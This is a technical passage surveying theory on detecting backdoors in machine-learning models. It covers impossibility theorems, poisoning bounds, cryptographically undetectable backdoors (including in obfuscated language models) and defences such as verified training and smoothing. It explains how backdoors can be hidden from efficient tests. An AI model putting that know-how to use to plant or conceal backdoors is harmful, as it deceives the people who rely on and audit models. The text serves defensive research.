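In the earlier Gaussian example, a backdoor shifts the weights of a million-weight model by a length of 10. For any fixed direction of the shift, the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is almost exactly 1. If the attacker picks the direction at random, Q becomes an average over all directions, and its distance from P is only about 0.03. Even a defender who knows P exactly can then achieve at most 51.4% accuracy.

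A defender with a finite number of reference models cannot be sure of her detector's false positive rate. Suppose that, with m ordinary clean models as references, the detector catches every backdoored model of some type. Suppose also that a share s of honest trainers use an unusual recipe whose models look just like the backdoored ones. If all her references are ordinary but the suspect model comes from an honest trainer who used the unusual recipe, she raises a false alarm. For an honest suspect, the probability of this combination is s(1 − s)^m, which is roughly 0.37/(m + 1) when s = 1/(m + 1).

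Unnervik and Marcel fitted their face-recognition detector to 18 clean networks. Without assumptions about the distribution of clean models, 18 networks are too few to guarantee a false positive rate below about 2% for a detector that catches every backdoor. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 37 clean reference networks. Ranking distances, as described earlier, achieves 1% with 99 test cases and some additional reference networks. A defender can use fewer if she assumes, for example, that clean weights follow a Gaussian distribution.

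### A detector that assumes nothing about the attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could work against every attacker. In their setup, a trainer draws n examples independently from a clean distribution D. If there is an attack, each example comes instead from the attacker's distribution D_b with probability r, the poisoning rate. A fixed algorithm then trains a model on the examples.

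The detector must determine whether an attack took place, when the prior probability of an attack is 1/2. It has error ε if it is wrong with probability at most ε for every allowed pair of D and D_b. Pichler and colleagues compare four detectors, each given at least as much information as the one before it.

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Model-only | The trained model and some clean examples |
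| Data-seeing | The training set and some clean examples |
| Clean-informed | The training set and the exact distribution D |
| Fully informed | The training set, D and D_b |

A data-seeing detector can train the model itself, so it can do anything a model-only detector can. A clean-informed detector can draw its own clean examples, and a fully informed one can ignore D_b. If a clean-informed detector must fail, so must a defender who has only the weights. Extra clean reference models would not help her, because a clean-informed detector can already train any number of them.

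An attack is undetectable if D and D_b are nearly identical. Pichler and colleagues therefore allow only pairs whose total variation distance is at least 1 − b, where b is a small number such as 0.001. A fully informed detector would easily recognise such attacks when most examples are poisoned.

Their impossibility theorem concerns the clean-informed detector. If there are infinitely many possible training examples and b is above zero, some attack brings its error as close to ½ as one likes, which is no better than guessing. If there are K possible examples and K is large, error ε requires at least about

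n = √( b K ln(1/(2ε)) )

training examples. More examples help because the detector sees the training set, and a larger set gives the attack more chances to show.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose all K examples are equally likely in clean data. An attacker secretly draws a list of bK examples from the clean distribution and takes every poisoned example from that list. The list covers at most a fraction b of the possible examples, so D and D_b are far enough apart to be an allowed pair. A detector with the list would identify the attack quickly.

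Without the list, the detector cannot distinguish the attacker's examples from clean data unless the attacker uses the same entry twice. With K = 1 billion and b = 0.001, the list has a million entries. Even if 100 training examples all come from it, the chance of a repeated entry is only about 0.5%. The detector's error, averaged over all possible lists, must therefore be at least 0.495, so at least one list gives an error that high. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes at least 1,268 training examples.

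For real data sets, the required numbers are usually absurd. The table uses ε = 0.1 and b = 0.001.

| Data set | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10^1888 | 10^942 |
| MNIST in pure black and white | 10^236 | 10^116 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^21.9 | 10^9 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^13.5 | 10^5 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | 60 |

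Only Iris, which has 150 flowers, is small enough to escape.

The MNIST figure overstates the difficulty for real digits, because the proof assumes that every possible pattern of pixels is equally likely. The argument also works for any clean distribution in which each individual example is very unlikely. Photographs probably meet this condition, since no two are exactly the same.

A more serious objection is that the attack in the proof does not plant a backdoor. The listed examples are ordinary, with the labels they would have in clean data, and there is no trigger. Pichler and colleagues define an attack by the distribution of the training data and do not require the model to respond to a trigger. Their theorem therefore rules out a detector that catches every possible change in the data, but a defender does not need one that general.

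They also give an example in which the attack does change the classifier. The detector applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the data along a single direction. An attacker who knew the direction altered the classifier's decisions without changing what the test measured. The test gave a p-value of 0.24 on 150 examples at a poisoning rate of 50%, so it did not flag the attack. The detector failed, but it was a simple one, and checking other directions could well have exposed the attack.

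### When detection is possible

Pichler and colleagues also prove that a clean-informed detector can succeed if there are few possible examples. It counts how often each one appears and flags the training set if the frequencies lie at least r(1 − b)/2 from D in total variation distance. Error ε is achievable if

n > K² ln(2K/ε) / (2r²(1 − b)²).

With ten possible examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and the same ε and b as before, about 27,000 training examples are enough. With a thousand possible examples, the formula gives about 500 million. The gap between the two theorems is wide because the number known to be necessary grows with √K, while the number known to be sufficient grows slightly faster than K².

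This positive result does not apply to a defender who has only the model, because training may destroy the evidence in the frequencies. In an extreme case, a training algorithm that returns the same weights whatever the data leaves nothing to detect, although it also cannot learn a backdoor.

The other way to make detection possible is to restrict the attacker. In clean MNIST images, the bottom right corner is always dark. If the defender knows that every attacker uses a bright pixel there, she can flag any training set that contains one. Her error is ½(1 − r)^n, which is the chance of an attack times the chance that no poisoned example was drawn. Even a fully informed detector could not do better.

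Pichler and colleagues connect this to out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising data that do not come from a known source. The problem is learnable if a rule learned from clean samples alone approaches the best possible rule for every allowed pair, to within a margin that depends only on the number of samples. They prove that the problem is learnable for whole training sets exactly when a data-seeing detector, given enough clean examples, can come within any chosen margin of a fully informed one. Whether clean data are enough therefore depends on which attacks are allowed. When they are enough, the theorem guarantees that a finite number of clean examples suffices, but it does not give that number.

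### What an adversary-aware detector assumes

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must be "adversary-aware," meaning that its designer has to assume something about the attacks or the clean data. The detector also has to work against attackers who know how it operates. Most weight-based detectors already rely on such assumptions, though these often go unstated. For example, the row-average test for image classifiers assumes that poisoning raises the average weight of the target class. The linear classifiers assume that a new backdoor will move the weights in roughly the same direction as those in the training collection. When designers state the assumption, buyers can tell which attacks the detector's error rates cover.

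A defender can also make detection easier by controlling how honest models are made. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority chooses the data set and architecture that a model provider must use, and could choose them for this purpose. The provider can still choose from an open-ended range of backdoor inputs, and the experiments could not cover them all. The paper tests an attack adapted to its detector, but acknowledges that a better attack may exist.

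*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) obtains a positive result by restricting the attacker differently. The attacker chooses the original function, and then a single input is picked at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

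The defender can learn from random samples what the function should output on the input, repeat this several times and take the majority answer. If that answer differs from the actual output, she flags the input. With unlimited computing time, her lowest possible error is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, capped at ½, the error from guessing. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible combination. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the error is on the order of 0.001.

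This result depends on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the original and altered functions interchangeable, leaving no way to tell which one was backdoored. The result also applies only to a defender who already has a suspicious input, such as someone monitoring a model in use, and not to a buyer who has only the weights.

### The limit for pure data poisoning

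If the attacker can influence training only through the data, the distance between the clean and poisoned data limits how detectable the backdoor is. Let d be the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions of a single training example. We can draw one example from each distribution jointly so that the two are identical with probability 1 − d. Repeating this independently n times gives two training sets that are identical with probability (1 − d)^n.

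Training on identical sets with the same seed produces the same model. The two models therefore differ with probability at most 1 − (1 − d)^n, and no test can separate their distributions by more than that. Hence

detectability ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^n ≤ nd.

The low-distance attack of Tang and colleagues has an estimated d of 0.0037 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The upper bound on detectability is then 50,000 × 0.0037 = 185, which is uninformative because detectability never exceeds 1. The estimate of d is doubtful, but a larger value would only weaken the bound. A small backdoor distance does not by itself guarantee a hidden backdoor, because a difference that is tiny in one example can become obvious over thousands. The measured detectability of this attack was 0.27, about 73 times d.

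The bound is useful only when nd is well below 1. With 50,000 examples and d = 0.000001, detectability is at most 0.05. But then the clean and poisoned training sets can be drawn so that they are identical at least 95% of the time, and in those runs the attack has no effect.

The same reasoning applies to any backdoor that works reliably. Suppose that poisoned training produces a model that responds to a particular trigger in 95% of runs, and clean training does so in 1%. These rates differ by 0.94, so the total variation distance between poisoned and clean models is at least 0.94. By the bound above, nd must also be at least 0.94. A data-poisoning attacker therefore cannot make nd small enough to hide a backdoor without also making the backdoor unreliable. He is protected because the defender does not know the trigger. If he chooses it at random from a large collection, she must test against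 an average over many versions of Q, as with the random directions in the Gaussian example.

### How much poisoning is enough

The bound stops being useful at about one poisoned example per training set. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one can be enough for a backdoor under stated conditions. Their attacker knows general facts about the training, such as the number of training examples and the largest possible input, but not the individual clean examples. Previous proofs needed either complete knowledge of the data or many more poisoned examples. The stated conditions matter because an attack's effect depends jointly on the clean data distribution, the trigger and the poisoning rate (*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, 2023).

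Peinemann and colleagues show that if the clean inputs have no component in the direction of the poisoned one, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as the clean model. They do not study detection, but this result implies that no test on clean inputs could tell the two models apart. Comparing their weights could distinguish them, at least for the linear classifiers in the paper, which are trained with a penalty on large weights. Training makes such a classifier's weight vector a weighted sum of its training inputs, so a clean one has a weight of exactly zero in the poisoned direction. A defender who knew which directions the clean data occupy could spot the poisoned model by its nonzero weight outside them. In deep networks, the random initial weights would obscure this difference.

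The number of poisoned examples also matters to a defender who wants to recover the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a model poisoned through its labels has learned this rule from examples. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training and learn the rule equally well. In experiments on language models with seven to nine billion weights, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker when the labels were exact. The defender's examples must include inputs known to carry the trigger, which a buyer inspecting a new model does not have.

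An attacker who controls more than the data can sometimes plant a backdoor that is both reliable and hidden. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for a restricted class of deep networks, the distributions of honest and backdoored models can be close in total variation distance, even with every weight visible. Networks in this class have a fixed random first layer that strongly compresses the input, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor lets its owner find different inputs with unusually similar outputs, which differs from forcing a chosen label. Honest models also have such pairs, so their existence is not evidence of tampering, but only the attacker knows where to find them. Unlimited computing time would not help a defender tell the models apart, whereas the white-box definition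 in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) requires only that no efficient test can do so.

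## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Total variation distance limits how well any test can distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, including tests too slow to run in practice. Clean and backdoored models can follow very different distributions that no practical test can tell apart. Cryptographers have used this fact to prove that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

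### Efficient tests and what they can see

Let P_n be the distribution of honestly trained models and Q_n the distribution of backdoored ones, where n, the security parameter, grows with the size of the problem. A test A takes a model and outputs 1 to flag it. Its advantage is

| Pr[A(Q_n) = 1] − Pr[A(P_n) = 1] |.

The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power. Without the time limit, the largest advantage is the total variation distance. Statistical indistinguishability is a stronger condition because it requires this distance to be small.

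Pseudo-random numbers show how large the gap can be between what a test could detect with unlimited time and what it can detect in practice. A good generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random bits is almost exactly 1. A detector with unlimited time could tell the two apart by trying every seed, but no known practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

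Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on the defender's access to the model. Black-box access lets her choose inputs and see the outputs, while white-box access gives her a complete description of the model, including every weight. Weight comparison needs white-box access, so it may still easily find a backdoor that is undetectable only with black-box access.

### From a hard problem to a theorem

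Nobody has proved, without relying on an unproven assumption, that two distributions can be far apart even though no efficient test can distinguish them. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP. Researchers instead assume that some well-studied problem has no efficient solution, then prove that a good backdoor detector could be used to solve it efficiently.

Suppose we need to decide whether a batch of random vectors came from source N or source H. Suppose also that an efficient procedure, without being told the source, turns vectors from N into an honestly trained model and vectors from H into a backdoored one. Anyone with a backdoor detector could then run the procedure on the batch and test the resulting model. If the detector flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, it will flag 60% of the batches from H and 10% of those from N. So if there is no efficient way to distinguish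 N from H, no such efficient detector exists.

This result covers detectors that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do. But it depends on the assumption and describes only what happens as n grows. Working out how many hours a detector would need for a particular network requires a separate estimate of how hard the underlying problem is at that size.

### Undetectable compared with what?

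In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The required change may differ between applications, unlike the fixed bright pixel in the digit network of Gu and colleagues.

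Under their definition, a backdoor is undetectable relative to a particular honest training procedure if, for any data distribution, the attacker's models are computationally indistinguishable from those the honest procedure produces. A backdoor that is undetectable relative to one procedure could therefore be obvious relative to another. The definition also guarantees that backdoored models are almost as accurate as honestly trained ones on ordinary data, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

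Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that ordinary data poisoning meets this standard, since existing statistical defences can detect its traces. Most of the detectors discussed so far were tested on poisoned models, so their successes do not contradict the theorems.

### Any model, if the defender sees only outputs

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. This is a mild assumption, since most of cryptography needs one-way functions.

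One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Goldwasser and colleagues use signatures to make a backdoor that responds only to inputs an outsider cannot create. Even a defender who can query both the original and backdoored models cannot efficiently find an input on which they differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many altered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones.

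The theorem does not protect the attacker if the defender looks inside the model, where the extra computation may be obvious. A defender with the clean original would learn nothing by comparing outputs but could find the backdoor immediately by comparing weights and architecture. Comparing weights is therefore the better choice here, whereas Jia and colleagues preferred to compare outputs because an attacker could keep the weights close to those of clean models.

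### White-box results for random features

The white-box theorems cover networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. Only the output layer learns from the data. In the random Fourier feature method, the classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) ),

where training sets the output weights w_i, and the honest procedure draws each vector g_i from a standard Gaussian distribution.

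To find the backdoor, a detector would have to distinguish such Gaussian vectors from vectors that look Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, along which their values bunch at regular intervals. This task is closely related to the continuous learning with errors problem. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution to that problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problems being hard.

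For a random ReLU network, the backdoor's undetectability depends on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. The task is to distinguish standard Gaussian vectors from vectors with slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. It is presumed hard because the planted clique problem is presumed hard. That problem asks whether someone has hidden a small group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

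Later papers sometimes conflate the two assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) attributes both white-box results to sparse PCA, but the original paper uses sparse PCA only for the ReLU result and bases the Fourier result on continuous learning with errors.

Both problems are hard because the defender does not know the direction. If she did, she could project the vectors onto it and look at the result, much as she could detect a short shift of known direction in the earlier Gaussian calculation. But with 10,000 coordinates, of which 100 matter, there are more than 10^241 possible sets of coordinates to try. The weights contain evidence of the backdoor, and a defender with unlimited computing time could find it if the network had enough hidden units, but efficient tests cannot.

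These results have three limitations that matter to a defender:

- The attacker tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer. In most neural networks, training then changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive this.
- The Fourier backdoor is replicable. Anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can activate the backdoor on other inputs, and a defender could use the same information to confirm that a suspect model has it.
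- The Fourier backdoor may give its owner no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, note that an outsider can efficiently find adversarial inputs that are stronger than those the key provides.

### General networks, if honest models are obfuscated

Obfuscation makes a program hard to understand without changing what it computes. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this idea. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Researchers have proposed constructions based on well-studied assumptions, but they are far too slow for practical use.

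*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) considers suppliers who obfuscate every network before release to protect trade secrets or private training data. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, such a supplier can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable in any of these networks. The paper extends the approach to language models under a further assumption about steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text.

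The result depends on honest suppliers obfuscating their models too. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that an attacker who obfuscates a backdoored model can't expect it to pass for an ordinary one. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring clean models to go through the same process.

This result therefore doesn't apply to a buyer who refuses obfuscated models. If she accepts them, weight comparison is of little use even against less skilled attackers, because obfuscation rewrites all of a model's weights so that they no longer resemble those of its base.

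### Backdoors hidden from unlimited computing power

In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the fixed random first layer compresses n inputs into m values. They prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 0.1. The distance falls as n/m grows, but too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

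They also give an efficient test that comes close to this limit. It measures the sum of the squared first-layer weights, which the backdoor lowers on average. With the same n and m, the layer has a million weights, and the sum for an honest model has a mean of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,414. The backdoor lowers the mean by about 100, or 0.07 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.52. A defender could run the test in seconds but would learn almost nothing from a single model.

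The key turns any input into a different one with almost the same output, rather than forcing a chosen label. The paper demonstrates this on a network that converts pictures of clothing into lists of numbers and is meant to give similar pictures similar lists. An altered picture of an ankle boot gets a list much closer to the original's than a picture of another ankle boot does. If a security system matched pictures by comparing such lists, an attacker might use this to cause a false match.

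The theorem's proof that the two distributions are close needs no unproven assumption, but its claim that the key gives its owner an advantage over efficient outsiders assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve. An outsider with unlimited computing time could find such pairs by exhaustive search, so the key would give its owner no advantage.

Many ordinary classifiers don't meet the requirement that later layers roughly preserve distances, because a layer that reduces hundreds of values to ten class scores maps some distant inputs to the same output. In the demonstration, the first layer has n = 784 and m = 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. Even without the logarithmic factor and the unknown constant, a value that large would allow fairly accurate detection. Bogdanov and colleagues leave determining the actual distance at such sizes to future work.

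In smaller experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues planted backdoors about a billion times stronger than the best solutions that three general search methods found. The theorem does not cover such strong backdoors, because the honest and backdoored distributions are no longer statistically close. They conjecture that efficient tests still fail to detect these backdoors. Their evidence includes a standard test of whether the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, which did not detect the backdoors. They also found that a well-known lattice algorithm can recover the planted solution if the backdoor is too strong, at least in small networks. A few failed tests are a reasonable basis for a conjecture, but they are much weaker evidence than a proof.

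### Attempts to reach trained deep networks

Choudhary and colleagues aim for a guarantee that covers trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. A published model has only one fixed set of weights, so they create a distribution of clean models by adding Gaussian noise to those weights. If the original classifier's decisions have a wide enough margin, the noisy versions give the same label as the original on every input, and should therefore count as clean. Choudhary and colleagues prove that distinguishing their backdoored models from these noisy versions is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

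The guarantee is weaker than the one in the original definition because this version of the sparse PCA assumption requires a detector's advantage to approach zero as the problem grows, but not to become negligible. A detector could still have a small advantage at any particular problem size.

Their experiments are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. The backdoored models' clean accuracy was within 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of the original's, depending on the data and architecture. Yet the noisy reference models are supposed to give the same labels as the original, and so have the same accuracy. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, the standard error on 10,000 test images is about 0.2 points, so a loss of 1.5 points would be easy to detect. If the backdoor caused the loss, an accuracy test would distinguish the backdoored models from the references. If the noise caused it, the references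 did not compute the same function as the original. Choudhary and colleagues report verifying the theorem's assumptions in all nine configurations, but the accuracy figures suggest that the guarantee does not describe these networks closely.

They also tested three existing detectors, whose average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. All three try to reconstruct the trigger. None subtracts the published model's weights from the suspect model's, which is the obvious approach when the suspect's base model is known.

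Bogdanov and colleagues mention another attempt from 2026, by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, which hides a backdoor in a classifier's internal representations. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence that it resists later defences as empirical. None of the white-box theorems described here covers the case where ordinary gradient descent has trained every layer of the network and the comparison is with ordinary honest training.

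| Result | What counts as a clean model | Main assumption | Backdoor hidden from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Output of any training procedure | One-way functions | Efficient black-box tests |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Network with random, untrained cosine units | Lattice problems, through continuous learning with errors | Efficient white-box tests |
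| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Network with random, untrained ReLU units | Sparse PCA | Efficient white-box tests |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained network, then obfuscated | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Efficient white-box tests |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep network with a random, compressing first layer | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the owner's advantage | All white-box tests, up to a small advantage |
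| Choudhary and colleagues | Published classifier with Gaussian noise added | Sparse PCA and a wide decision margin | Efficient white-box tests, up to an advantage that shrinks with size |

### Why more reference models do not help

As with Pichler and colleagues' detectors, collecting more clean models would not overcome these results, because a detector can train its own references. Honest training is efficient, so a detector that trained 50 clean models before testing the suspect model would still be efficient, and the white-box theorems already rule it out.

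Examples of backdoored models don't help the defender either. The theorem holds even if she knows the attacker's training algorithm, which is efficient, so she could use it to make thousands of backdoored models, each with its own key, and train a classifier on their weights. That classifier would still fail on a model with a new key. The linear classifiers in the TrojAI rounds failed when their training examples were unrepresentative, but this one would fail even if its examples were perfectly representative.

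### Fixed seeds and verifiable randomness

Reference models become much more useful if the defender can fix the randomness of honest training. If the data and code are also fixed, honest training produces a single set of weights instead of a distribution, so she can repeat the training and check whether she gets the same weights.

In the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training, and otherwise follows the agreed procedure exactly. He can reveal all the numbers he chose, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honest ones. A defender who repeated the training with those numbers would reproduce the same model, including the backdoor, and would wrongly conclude that it was clean.

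Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that he drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, if at least one is honest. For example, the client could choose a short seed and require the trainer to expand it with a standard generator. If the network's first layer is random and never changes, she could then regenerate that layer and compare it with the one she received, without doing any training.

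Where training changes every layer, she has to check the training as well. She could repeat all of it, or randomly chosen parts as in replicated training. A trainer could also supply a cryptographic proof that he ran the agreed computation, though producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. If she repeats the training on a different machine, rounding differences may prevent an exact match. She has to allow some distance between the two sets of weights, and an attacker may be able to hide a backdoor within that distance.

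Verified training also works only if both sides have agreed on a training procedure. That suits a client who is renting computing power, but a client who is paying for expertise and lets the supplier decide how to train the model has no agreed procedure to verify. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this second case considerably harder and leave it open.

### When the exact base model is known

Knowing the exact base model changes the problem, because Choudhary and colleagues' theorem compares a backdoored model with noisy copies of the base, not with the base itself. If a supplier claims to be passing on a published model unchanged, the buyer can compare its weights with the published ones and reject the model if they differ at all, without needing to know whether the difference is harmless noise or a backdoor.

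A buyer can require that a model's weights match the published file, which is an easy condition for an honest supplier to meet. This is stricter than testing for a backdoor, because it also rejects models with different weights that behave exactly like the clean one. A detector meant only to determine whether a backdoor exists should not reject those models.

If the supplier claims to have fine-tuned the model, she expects the weights to differ, but not by what looks like independent Gaussian noise. Khilar found that the weight changes from unrelated clean fine-tunes had much in common. The supplier would have to explain why he had added noise to the weights. The theorem does not establish whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in the kind of difference that genuine fine-tuning produces, the case most subtraction-based methods try to address.

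### Defence without detection

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. One common approach is to train the model a little further on clean data, but Choudhary and colleagues found that this did not consistently reduce their attack's success. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent cannot change, because every gradient is zero. Such a network would look suspicious, though, because training an ordinary network on new data changes its weights.

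They also analyse smoothing, in which the defender runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and averages the outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the smoothed outputs on two inputs x and y differ by at most

(e√2/σ) ‖x − y‖ ≈ 3.84 ‖x − y‖/σ.

This holds for any model, even a maliciously designed one. The published proof omits a cross term when it expands a squared length, but the bound is still true. The noisy copies of x and y come from Gaussian distributions whose total variation distance is at most ‖x − y‖/(σ√(2π)). The average of a function with values between −1 and 1 differs between these distributions by at most twice that distance, which gives a tighter bound of about 0.8 ‖x − y‖/σ.

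Smoothing can also make correct answers less accurate. If the right answer changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. In an example based on the paper's choice of parameters, d is 1,000,000, L is about 0.00003 and σ is 3.16, so the average error rises by at most 0.2. Changing one coordinate by 1 can move the smoothed output by at most 0.25, but changing 16 coordinates by 1 each raises that limit to 1, which is enough to turn a confident answer into an uncertain one.

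The defender also has to run the model many times for each input. By the standard bound, estimating the smoothed output with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs to get within 0.1 and about 106,000 to get within 0.01. She must also guess how large a change the backdoor uses. An attacker who knows σ can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

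*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) relies on the structure of the correct answers instead. Suppose inputs are strings of bits and the correct answer f is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) with addition modulo 2. To find f(x), the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and r, and adds the two outputs. Each of these inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing x carefully. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over five independent tries is wrong less than once in 10,000. The paper extends this method to certain more complicated functions. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for the correct labels of photographs.

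Christiano and colleagues describe a defender who checks inputs for a randomly chosen trigger, without having to decide beforehand whether the model has a backdoor. They prove that she can do this efficiently whenever the type of function is efficiently learnable. For general programs of moderate size, however, they use indistinguishability obfuscation to show that no efficient defence of this kind exists. Decision trees lie between these cases, since they can be easier to defend than to learn. A defender therefore benefits from accepting only certain kinds of model, even if she never finds out which of them contain backdoors.
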